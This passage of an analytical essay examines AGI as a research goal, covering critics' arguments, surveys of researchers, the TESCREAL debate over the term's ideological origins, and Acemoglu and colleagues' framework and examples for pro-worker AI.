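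By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more emphasis on how much change AI could bring. In 2025 they had called its long-term effect on growth uncertain, but when they launched a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, they described advanced AI as transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to set the pace of that change.

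The title refers to a chart whose two axes show how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles. Many AI executives score high only on potential, and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People who want technology to fit around existing professions and rules score high only on obstacles. The "missing quadrant" is for those who score high on both. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast might say that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster.

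They do see AI that automates AI research as a serious possible turning point. They have begun testing whether agents can do open-ended research and plan to repeat the tests as models improve. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and Narayanan had already acknowledged in 2025 that such self-improvement might have sudden effects, but pointed out that a system could meet a definition of AGI without being close to self-improvement. This makes self-improvement more useful to monitor than AGI.

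### AGI in policy debates

AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, is more concerned with how people use the promise of AGI in politics. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a future machine could solve nearly any problem, then nearly any expense or harm involved in building it seems justified. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate. According to the institute, he reasoned that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, so AGI has the best chance of doing it.

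The promise of AGI can also help sell a project. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with a White House event in January 2025 at which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced a huge investment in AI infrastructure. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said there that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

These examples show that powerful people make this argument, but not that it changes what governments do. American officials had other reasons to support AI companies, including competition with China. AI Now Institute itself describes a billion-dollar AI programme under President Reagan in the 1980s, which drew on similar hopes and fears before anyone used the term AGI. The programme's failure is a good reason to be wary of grand promises, but its history also suggests that people would keep making them without the term.

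Talk of AGI can also open a debate. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), for example, held an event on AGI and global risk and published a report on it. AI Now would probably not be reassured, because it thinks warnings about catastrophic AI make AI companies' products look more powerful than they are.

### What researchers say

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its community about AGI for a report on the future of the field. It received 475 responses, two-thirds from people in academia and about a fifth from students (AAAI, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% prioritised "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% "the direct pursuit of AGI". Asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", 76% thought it "unlikely" or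 "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, so fewer than 475 people may have answered those on AGI. Only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body. If the same share answered those on AGI, the sample would be about 147 people, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is far too small to overturn a 77% majority, but people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

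The wording is a bigger problem, because the two options are not really opposites. A researcher could want to pursue AGI directly and also want its benefits to justify its risks. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, most respondents did not support a halt to AGI research. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, but researchers can expect AGI without thinking that the field should organise itself around it. All these answers predate the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, which may have changed some minds, particularly about scaling.

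### The results of pursuing generality

Those breakthroughs are the best reason to doubt the paper's advice. Researchers used to build separate programs to translate, summarise and answer questions, and a single language model now does all three. The models that solve open mathematical problems and write most of the leading companies' code came from laboratories trying to build general systems. If the field had divided its computing power evenly among many modest goals in 2020, perhaps nobody would have trained a model large enough to show these abilities.

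But specialised systems have also had major successes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came from DeepMind, a company that wanted AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan say that language models are mediocre at chess on their own, and that a general agent would play best by downloading a chess program. The mathematical results also came from applying general models to precise problems, where a computer can often check each step of a proof. This fits the advice to set specific goals fairly well, even though it counts against spreading resources thinly.

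The goal lottery argument therefore looks less convincing than it did in 2025. Commercial incentives still favour AGI, but pursuing generality has now shown considerable engineering merit. Bad science is a smaller problem where results are easy to check, but remains serious in open-ended work. Careful papers mostly avoid the illusion of consensus, but it persists in arguments about whether AGI has arrived.

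The other three traps still largely apply. A high score does not determine which abilities a society should want machines to have. The generality debt remains because a hospital that buys a general model still has to find out whether it is safe for its own patients. Exclusion may even have become worse, because the successes of 2026 depended on computing power that few universities could afford. Those successes also give the companies that own the computing power more reason to keep choosing the field's goals themselves.

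## The argument that the goal came from a small ideological community

Critics who think AGI is a poor research goal have to explain why so many capable people adopted it. One explanation is that the goal came from a small community of technologists with unusual beliefs about the future, who found rich backers at the right moment. Much of this history is public, but critics disagree about what it means. Some connect AGI with eugenics, some with the social standing of a narrow elite, and some with religion.

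### How the term AGI spread

Researchers have had this ambition since the field began. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in a proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Are you feeling it?*, a 2025 essay by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review, quotes their hope of making machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". In 1965 Herbert Simon, another pioneer, forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence*.

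When such forecasts failed, most researchers turned to narrower problems. The larger ambition survived mainly on the fringes, especially among transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. In the early 1990s many of them gathered around Max More's Extropy Institute, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a young writer on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some expected a "Singularity", when self-improving machines would advance beyond human understanding. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He soon came to fear that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and the institute began working to prevent that.

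The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which discussed military risks. Gubrud used the term to mean systems that could rival or surpass the human brain and serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This is very close to OpenAI's definition two decades later, and it already describes AGI as a replacement for people at work.

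Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, arrived at it separately. He recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI under the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for other ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition in mind and was thinking more of a field of study than of a thing to build.

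Goertzel started an annual AGI conference in 2008, and in 2010 Legg took the term to DeepMind, which he founded with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg remembers "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, thought the idea was loony. Goertzel credits much of the change in attitude to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which presented Yudkowsky's ideas in a form that people like Bill Gates and Elon Musk would read.

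### Who backed the first AGI companies

The same people also helped the first AGI companies find money. According to Heaven, Yudkowsky gets the credit for introducing DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of its first big backers. Thiel had already given money to Yudkowsky's institute, and Goertzel had worked for Thiel's hedge fund. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres adds that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations that study threats to humanity's survival, was another early investor in DeepMind. Thiel and Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI" and had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate it.

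Some of Anthropic's early money also came from this community. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru said that Anthropic "got hundreds of millions of dollars from Effective Altruism", a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, in a public discussion with Torres that Truthdig transcribed as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The amount is about right for investors with ties to the movement, which is not itself an organisation that could own shares. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's best-known donor, led a $580 million round the following year, a few months before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

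This is good evidence of a network but weaker evidence of a shared purpose, because people can invest in a company to get rich, to watch over it or to make history. Thiel's views differed from those of the people he had funded. By late 2023 he was reportedly warning Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff".

### TESCREAL and eugenics

Gebru and Torres make the most ambitious claim about this network. While writing a paper together, they kept having to list the same movements after each person's name. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, a member of the Extropian movement, a close colleague of Goertzel and a founder of longtermism. His institute at Oxford also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL to shorten the list.

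| Movement | Central idea | Prominent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for example with much longer lives or new senses | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Humanity should pursue perpetual progress and self-transformation; the first organised form of modern transhumanism | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people, and could bring about a much better world | Ray Kurzweil |
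| Cosmism (modern) | People will merge with technology, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to form truer beliefs and make better decisions | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do as much good as they can | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics | William MacAskill |

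Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), they drew on leading figures' writings, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. They distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and tried to change populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and stopping others. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation.

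In this argument, transhumanism connects eugenics to AGI. One of its early champions was the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres reason that if selective breeding could produce the best possible humans, technology might produce something better than humans, and that AGI continues this project. They also argue that old prejudices survived, particularly a fixation on IQ. Torres points out that Bostrom once included the chance that less intellectually gifted people would have more children in a list of possible threats to humanity's future. In the 1990s Bostrom also sent a racist email about intelligence to the Extropians' mailing list. He later apologised, but Torres objects that he didn't withdraw the claim.

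Goertzel's own account of the name gives the argument some support. He liked "general intelligence" partly for its connection with the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But this shows only that he borrowed a concept from psychology, and many psychologists who use it have no interest in controlling who has children.

The argument linking Huxley to a programmer at OpenAI is weak in several places. Modern transhumanists mostly say that individuals should choose their own enhancements, whereas first-wave eugenicists wanted the state or society to choose for them. Torres replies that voluntary enhancement would also restrict freedom in practice. That may be true of genetic engineering, but it has little bearing on language models. Worries about birth rates also fit poorly with the pursuit of AGI, because anyone who expects machines to surpass every human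 mind within a few decades has little reason to care about the average IQ of people born a century from now.

The other half of the thesis is that the movements' shared vision of abundance, immortality and life among the stars motivates the race to AGI. This claim has better support because several people who started the race have said so. Hassabis has described a future in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and in his "Cosmist Manifesto" Goertzel looks forward to people leaving biology behind. In *The Acronym*, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google pursue profit, but considers the ideology "no less integral". Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who work on AGI neither hold these beliefs nor notice how close they are to them.

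The number of people who count as believers depends heavily on the definition. Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone with links to more than one of the movements. That would include a nurse who reads about cognitive biases on the rationalist website LessWrong and gives to malaria charities that effective altruists recommend, even if she found the idea of colonising space ridiculous. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of assumptions about AGI, warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

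### Vision and persuasion

*Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and Johnson, argues that powerful people often choose a technology's direction because they have a compelling vision and enough status to persuade everyone else. This explanation of how a few people could steer a technology doesn't depend on a hidden ideological ancestry. The book's main example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal. His success gave him such prestige that investors backed his plan for a canal without locks at Panama, despite engineers' doubts. Disease and accidents killed roughly 22,000 people, and the company went bankrupt. Acemoglu and Johnson describe today's technology leaders as a "vision oligarchy", a group with similar backgrounds, passions and blind spots.

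On this account, the danger is that success in one field gives people authority in another, and that those who will bear the consequences have no say. This can happen without anyone being a eugenicist or insincere, and de Lesseps, for example, believed in his canal.

The spread of the idea of AGI fits this fairly well. Goertzel had been promoting much the same idea for years, but it gained acceptance when an Oxford philosopher put it in a serious book and a well-funded company adopted it. But status cannot be the whole explanation. Goertzel says that the concept "genuinely started to seem more plausible" when researchers tried GPT-4 in 2023 and it worked better than they had expected. De Lesseps's backers had no similar evidence, since they invested before any stretch of the Panama canal was working. The vision also did not persuade everyone, since most of the researchers who answered the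 AAAI's survey did not put the direct pursuit of AGI first.

Acemoglu and Johnson's version of the argument also fits the concern about jobs better than the TESCREAL version does. None of the seven movements defines itself by what should happen to workers, and transhumanists want to make people more capable, which is closer to augmentation than to automation. Acemoglu says the industry's leaders underrate human skills, and such leaders could steer AI toward replacing workers even if they had no interest in immortality.

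### AGI as a faith

Other critics compare the belief in AGI to a religion. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, describes a company retreat where OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, burned a wooden effigy. The effigy represented an AGI that had seemed good but turned out to be deceitful. Hao likens the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took other people's land and labour while promising them progress. In her account, faith in AGI gives the companies a similarly grand mission with which to justify what they take.

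Heaven prefers to compare belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argues that both have a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, promise a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and offer a hope of salvation. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in 2025, for example, they predicted a later date for AGI instead of doubting that it would come. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking at McMaster University, told Heaven about an Arizona group whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided the dead must have done something wrong.

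Heaven admits that the comparison is imperfect and that believers in AGI have produced "often jaw-dropping results", which is a large exception. The Arizona group had no evidence that anyone could live forever, while the people who pursued AGI have since built systems that solve famous mathematical problems. In 2025 the philosopher Shannon Vallor told Heaven that there was no real evidence that AGI was inevitable and around the corner. People still have to take its inevitability on faith, but they can now reasonably argue about whether it is close. Moving a forecast after a disappointing product isn't irrational if people also move it after a surprising success.

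Comparisons between AI and religion predate chatbots. An article from the Social Science Research Council cites Robert Geraci's 2008 study of the paradise imagined by the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. The article notes that upheaval comes before the new Eden, as in many Judeo-Christian stories. The comparison has since spread beyond academics and the political left. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, an article in a Catholic magazine, Sammons (2026) calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism". Writing for a policy audience in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) calls it a cult whose ultimate goal is to automate away human labour and replace democracy with rule by a few rich men.

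Maréchal's claim about labour goes further than the beliefs she describes. Believers who want a machine to solve all of humanity's problems may accept that it will take people's jobs without aiming for that. Her evidence about money is more useful. When Musk's company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch was that the industry is close to AGI or superintelligence.

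The religious comparison at least treats AI developers' beliefs as sincere. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. This is only one former employee's account, but it is evidence against the theory that talk of catastrophe is only marketing. It also makes the companies' behaviour harder to explain by belief alone, since people who expect a technology to kill them would normally have a strong reason to stop building it.

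### Replies from people who know the movements

The best-known defence, the writer Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws.

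Brennan argues that Torres treats shared assumptions as a shared creed. An effective altruist may worry about dangerous AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements. Brennan also sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning in improving this world, which humanists have done openly since at least 1933.

Much of the essay is about whether the movements are dangerous. Torres cites Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better for one person to suffer fifty years of torture than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck in the eye. Brennan answers that moral philosophers invent repugnant cases all the time to test their principles, and that nobody could carry this one out. Brennan concedes that the danger lies in rationalists and effective altruists acting on philosophical conclusions more than most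 people do. But they also worry about following an argument too far, and large donors in the movement divide their money between present and future people.

Torres also fears that longtermists would sacrifice people alive today for trillions who might live later. Brennan replies that most people who work on AI risk think the danger is likely and close, so they don't need to count trillions of future people to justify their concern. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it under almost any ethical theory, so the disagreement on this point is mostly about facts.

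That is a good answer to the charge of fanaticism, but it does not address the historical claim, because the movements could be harmless and still have given the industry its goal. Brennan's closing argument is weaker. Brennan dismisses Torres's criticism because Torres rejects economic growth and technological progress, but Torres might still be right about who funded DeepMind even if wrong about growth.

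James Hughes, a sociologist and long-standing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL thesis from the left. In a 2023 essay, they call it a conspiracy theory in which a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promotes a toxic set of ideas. They share some of the criticisms of those elites, but they say that each of the philosophies also has a progressive wing, which the critics ignore, and that condemning the philosophies wholesale discourages the left from thinking about the future at all. For example, a transhumanist who wants public hospitals to offer longer lives to everyone has little in common politically with a billionaire who funds a private longevity company.

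"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a label. Gebru and Torres mostly describe public links between people who wrote, invested and argued under their own names, and their argument doesn't depend on a secret plan. The point about politics is better, because it shows that the same ideas can support very different programmes. A person's transhumanism is therefore weak evidence of whether they want AI to replace workers.

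The community is even more deeply split over whether to build AGI at all. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend their start-up, Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, against critics who say it will destroy the world. They are replying to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for an international ban. Mechanize and the best-known campaigners against the technology it would need both came from this small community.

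Gebru and Torres can answer that people may speed up something they oppose. Yudkowsky warned about AGI for two decades, yet Altman says he got many of its builders interested in it. AI Now Institute likewise says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The disagreements therefore don't refute the claim that the movements were influential, but they do count against attributing that influence to a single ideology with a single aim.

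### What the origins can settle

The origin of an idea does not determine whether it is right. Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in hiring and lending. The same principle applies to the critics' arguments. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language about millenarian beliefs to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if that is accurate, it would not make the critics wrong about AGI.

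An idea's origins do matter when people accept it on someone else's authority. Most investors and politicians cannot judge whether AGI is near or would cure diseases, so they rely on what the builders tell them. If the builders formed their hopes decades before there was much evidence, outsiders should discount those hopes somewhat and look harder at what the systems can do. They should treat the builders' fears the same way, since many came from the same mailing lists.

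The history is most convincing as an explanation of when the goal was revived. McCarthy and Simon show that computer scientists could want human-level machines without the Extropians, and someone would probably have revived the goal eventually. But in 2010 most of the field thought it was foolish, and ordinary investors had little reason to fund it. A few believers with rich friends could make a large difference then, when a few million dollars was enough to start a laboratory.

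The early circles matter less now that the sums involved are much larger. In September 2025 OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion, more than 150 times the size of the round that Bankman-Fried led for Anthropic. Companies without much connection to those circles have also joined the race. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2024 that his company would build general intelligence, more than a year after ChatGPT had shown how many people would use such a product.

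Belief and profit are hard to separate, partly because belief has commercial uses. One senior AI executive told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were any further off, the company could not recruit people from Jane Street, a high-paying trading firm. Sutskever's later company, Safe Superintelligence, said at its founding in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. That decision seems to come from conviction, but investors have given the company billions of dollars, presumably because they expect a return.

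This makes changing the founders' beliefs a less promising way to get AI that assists workers than it would have been in 2015. If Altman or Hassabis lost interest in AGI, their companies would still have data centres to pay for, competitors to keep up with and shareholders who had invested on the promise of AGI.

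## The proposal for pro-worker AI

The proposal that AI should assist workers belongs to a tradition nearly as old as the pursuit of human-level machines. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist and computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped for partnerships between people and computers that would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. A computer could do much of that, leaving him to ask the questions and judge the answers. Licklider accepted that machines might one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, but he thought the years of partnership before then, whether ten or five hundred, would be exceptionally creative.

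Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart developed the idea further in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He imagined an architect designing a building at a screen while a computer tracked the measurements and showed the effect of each change. Engelbart insisted that people would also need new methods and training to make the best use of such machines. His laboratory later invented the computer mouse. Both men wanted to help people solve harder problems, but they said little about how the tools would affect wages.

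Acemoglu and colleagues share Licklider's hope, but they also require pro-worker AI to make human skills and expertise more valuable, a test that does concern wages. They think the partnership has become practical because AI can handle work that has no fixed rules. Older software could run a payroll, where programmers can specify every step in advance, but it was little help in planning a lesson or remodelling a kitchen. AI learns from examples and can take in messy information, so it can advise people who have to use their judgement.

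They also expect AI to be better at advising most experts than at replacing them, because an adviser can make more mistakes and still be useful. A robotic surgeon has to be right almost every time, while a stethoscope that misses things still helps because the doctor decides what the sounds mean. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, and AI agents already finish many day-long programming jobs by themselves. It is stronger where mistakes are dangerous and hard to spot, or where the work is done by hand.

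### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds. All five raise output per hour of work, so higher productivity alone does not show that a technology helps workers. The kinds differ in how they affect expertise and the labour share.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper that replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
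| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, lighting that responds to people in a room | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, possibly down for those already doing the work | Up or down | Ambiguous |

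Labour-augmenting technology makes people better at tasks they already do, and capital-augmenting technology does the same for machines. Either can help or hurt workers, depending on how much more customers buy. If electricians work twice as fast and the price of wiring a house halves, total spending on wiring falls by 25% if customers order 50% more of it, but rises by 50% if they order three times as much.

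Automating technology hurts workers more when their work requires specialised training. If electricians needed specialised training to install cable, a cable-laying robot makes that training nearly worthless, whatever job they do next. They lose much less if anyone could learn the work in a few hours.

Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do tasks that used to require more expertise. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen once took one person to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can do it alone. The technician becomes more valuable, while the others' skills become less scarce unless they can move on to harder cases.

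Technology that creates new tasks requires know-how that people did not need before. Ethernet and fibre optics made the wiring of buildings more complicated, so electricians had to learn how to plan, install and maintain it. Large datasets created work for data scientists. American official statistics had no category for them until 2018, but by 2024 the country had 246,000, with median earnings of $113,000.

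In this framework, only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. New tasks raise demand for labour and therefore the labour share, whereas faster work on old tasks may only lower prices. New tasks also do not devalue the expertise of any established group of workers, because nobody was doing them before.

The word "unambiguously" applies to the category, but most inventions belong to several categories at once. The car created work for mechanics and took it from people who bred, shod and drove horses. New jobs can also be poor ones. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but they were quick to learn and paid little. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as closer to "more work" than to "new work".

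They also don't think a technology has to be pro-worker to be worth having. Measuring blood glucose, for example, used to take considerable expertise. Automation made it cheap and easy for people with diabetes, which is plainly good whatever its effect on pay.

### Three tools for the same airline

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance to show how much design matters. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and avionics technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Most train at an approved school or in the military and then take federal exams. An airline wants them to keep its planes safe and flying at the lowest cost, and each of the three tools would help them do that.

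The *Aviation Maintenance Automator* is supposed to make repairs so easy that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do them. A worker wears a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones and heat sensors, and the software gives instructions. Its developers eventually hope to replace the worker with a robot. Until then an airline still needs workers, but it has no reason to pay them a trained mechanic's wage, so wages would fall even if it hired more people.

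The *AMT Assistant*, named for the maintenance technicians who use it, works with mechanics who already know the job. A mechanic uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes from the aircraft, and the software prompts for more detail, suggests tests and repairs, and fills in the paperwork. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. With this help, mechanics can tackle rare faults they previously couldn't fix. But junior mechanics can also do jobs that airlines once kept for senior ones, so the Assistant narrows the gap in expertise as well as extending mechanics' skills, and some experienced mechanics could lose out.

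AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. The mechanics practise on virtual rockets, then get live help as they start on real ones. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this tool unequivocally pro-worker because almost nobody does the work yet, so the trainees undercut no one. They admit that such cases are rare. They are less worried that today's trainees may complain when "AMT Liftoff II" makes it even easier for others to join the field, since most people dislike competition.

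The example shows that tools with the same purpose can have very different effects on the same expertise. But the Automator and the Assistant are less distinct than they look. If the Assistant's recommendations became accurate enough, an airline could give it to untrained staff and tell them to follow every instruction, and only certification rules would prevent this. Liftoff prepares people for new work but depends on rocket companies to create that work, so it would do little for mechanics' pay if nobody were building more rockets.

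The Automator would also have some benefits. Pilots and cabin crew would spend less time on the ground, and people in worse-paid jobs could become maintenance workers without years of training. Ride-hailing apps similarly opened taxi driving to newcomers, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not count those apps as pro-worker either.

### The five examples

Acemoglu and colleagues give five examples of AI tools that they think are or could be pro-worker, though they have doubts about several. Four of the tools already exist, and the researchers are helping to develop the fifth.

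Schneider Electric's *Electrician's Assistant* compares pictures and descriptions of faulty equipment with a large database of past problems and suggests what to try next. Engineers with graduate degrees used to read factories' sensor data and requests for help, write maintenance reports, and translate them for the client. The tool now drafts and translates the reports, and engineers correct them. Acemoglu and colleagues expect this to increase demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages and concede that the tool could also let more people compete for the same work. The only reported result is that reports take half as long, which labour-augmenting technology would also achieve. The case for calling the tool pro-worker depends more on their judgement that engineers can now take on assignments previously beyond them.

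The US patent office began adding AI to its search software in 2021. To decide whether an invention is new, an examiner searches earlier patents and publications, and might spend a full day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. One of the AI features, *More Like This*, finds documents that resemble one the examiner has already marked as relevant, even if they use different words. It returns results in seconds, while the old system took hours. By June 2024, almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features. Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool pro-worker only tentatively. If examiners use the time they save to make deeper comparisons, their expertise becomes more valuable, but if they just process applications faster, the office may need fewer of them.

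The *Teacher's AI-Aid*, which does not exist yet, would use short quizzes and live information from the classroom to work out what each pupil is struggling with, then suggest how to group the pupils and what to teach each group. The teacher could ignore the suggestions. Its developers plan to test it in a large Indian state and later in Kenya and Nigeria. Acemoglu and colleagues think schools might eventually want more teachers, because small groups work better with more adults in the room. That is possible, but schools would also need the money to hire them.

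A delivery platform in China built the simplest of the tools. Its couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, which is difficult for those with impaired hearing. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders than others with similar experience and got more bad reviews. In 2024 the platform's developers added a chatbot to the app that turns the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Acemoglu and colleagues say the chatbot fits their definition even though it is so simple, because it makes the couriers' existing skill at getting food to customers more valuable. In this case a little automation was pro-worker because it took over one easy task that had been holding the couriers back.

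The remaining tool, *Empowerment Companion*, helps cleaners. A start-up developed it with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. The software reads work orders and gives each cleaner a series of prompts, with advice such as which product will remove a grease stain. It then uses computer vision to check the finished work and alerts the cleaner to any remaining tasks. Employers may save on training and supervision.

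Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion with Amazon Flex, an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology, but they would not call Flex pro-worker. They attribute the difference to intention, because Empowerment Companion is meant to support workers' autonomy, while Flex is apparently meant to control them centrally. They do not know which design works better. They also cannot rule out that employers will find Empowerment Companion more profitable if they use it as Amazon uses Flex.

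Software that checks a cleaner's work to help the cleaner also produces a record that a manager could use to dismiss the cleaner. A social enterprise that exists to employ disabled people has good reasons not to use the record this way, but an ordinary cleaning contractor might not. If intention makes the difference, judging whether a tool is pro-worker requires looking at how the employer uses it as well as at the software.

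Acemoglu and colleagues treat coercive AI surveillance as the opposite of pro-worker technology. One example is Teleperformance, a call-centre company that used cameras to watch employees in their homes in Colombia. Its system marked people as "idle" if they stopped typing or moving the mouse for too long, and sent managers screenshots when it detected them eating at their desks. Employers who can enforce effort this way have less reason to encourage it by sharing profits.

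Most of the examples fit the broad definition of pro-worker AI better than the strict category of new task creation. They make workers faster or open a job to people who could not do it as well before. The new tasks are mostly ones that workers might do later. This mismatch helps explain why economists such as Gans dispute the definition.

### New work since 1940

The historical argument for the proposal starts from the fact that rich countries, which automate most, tend to have higher labour shares. In 2020 labour received 60.5% of national output in North America and 43.4% in northern Africa. This comparison is only suggestive, because countries also differ in other ways, such as how much they earn from oil. Automation by itself lowers the labour share, as it seems to have done in American manufacturing since the early 1980s. If nothing had offset this effect, two centuries of automation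 should have left workers with very little.

Acemoglu and colleagues think that new expert tasks do by far the most to offset the effects of automation on workers. Automation also creates some jobs indirectly, such as designing and repairing the machines, but studies of the United States since the Second World War mostly find that this effect is small.

Economists long had no good way to count new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) found one in the manuals that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. The manuals list about 30,000 occupational titles, and staff add new ones as they appear. "Technician, fingernail" was added in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. This method records new work with a delay. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but "Airplane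 Designer" was not added until 1950.

Autor and colleagues estimated, by comparing successive editions, that more than six in ten workers in 2018 were in specialities introduced after 1940. Many of these jobs are new versions of old ones, so the share of workers doing an entirely new kind of work is smaller. A solar electrician, for example, needs extra training but is still an electrician.

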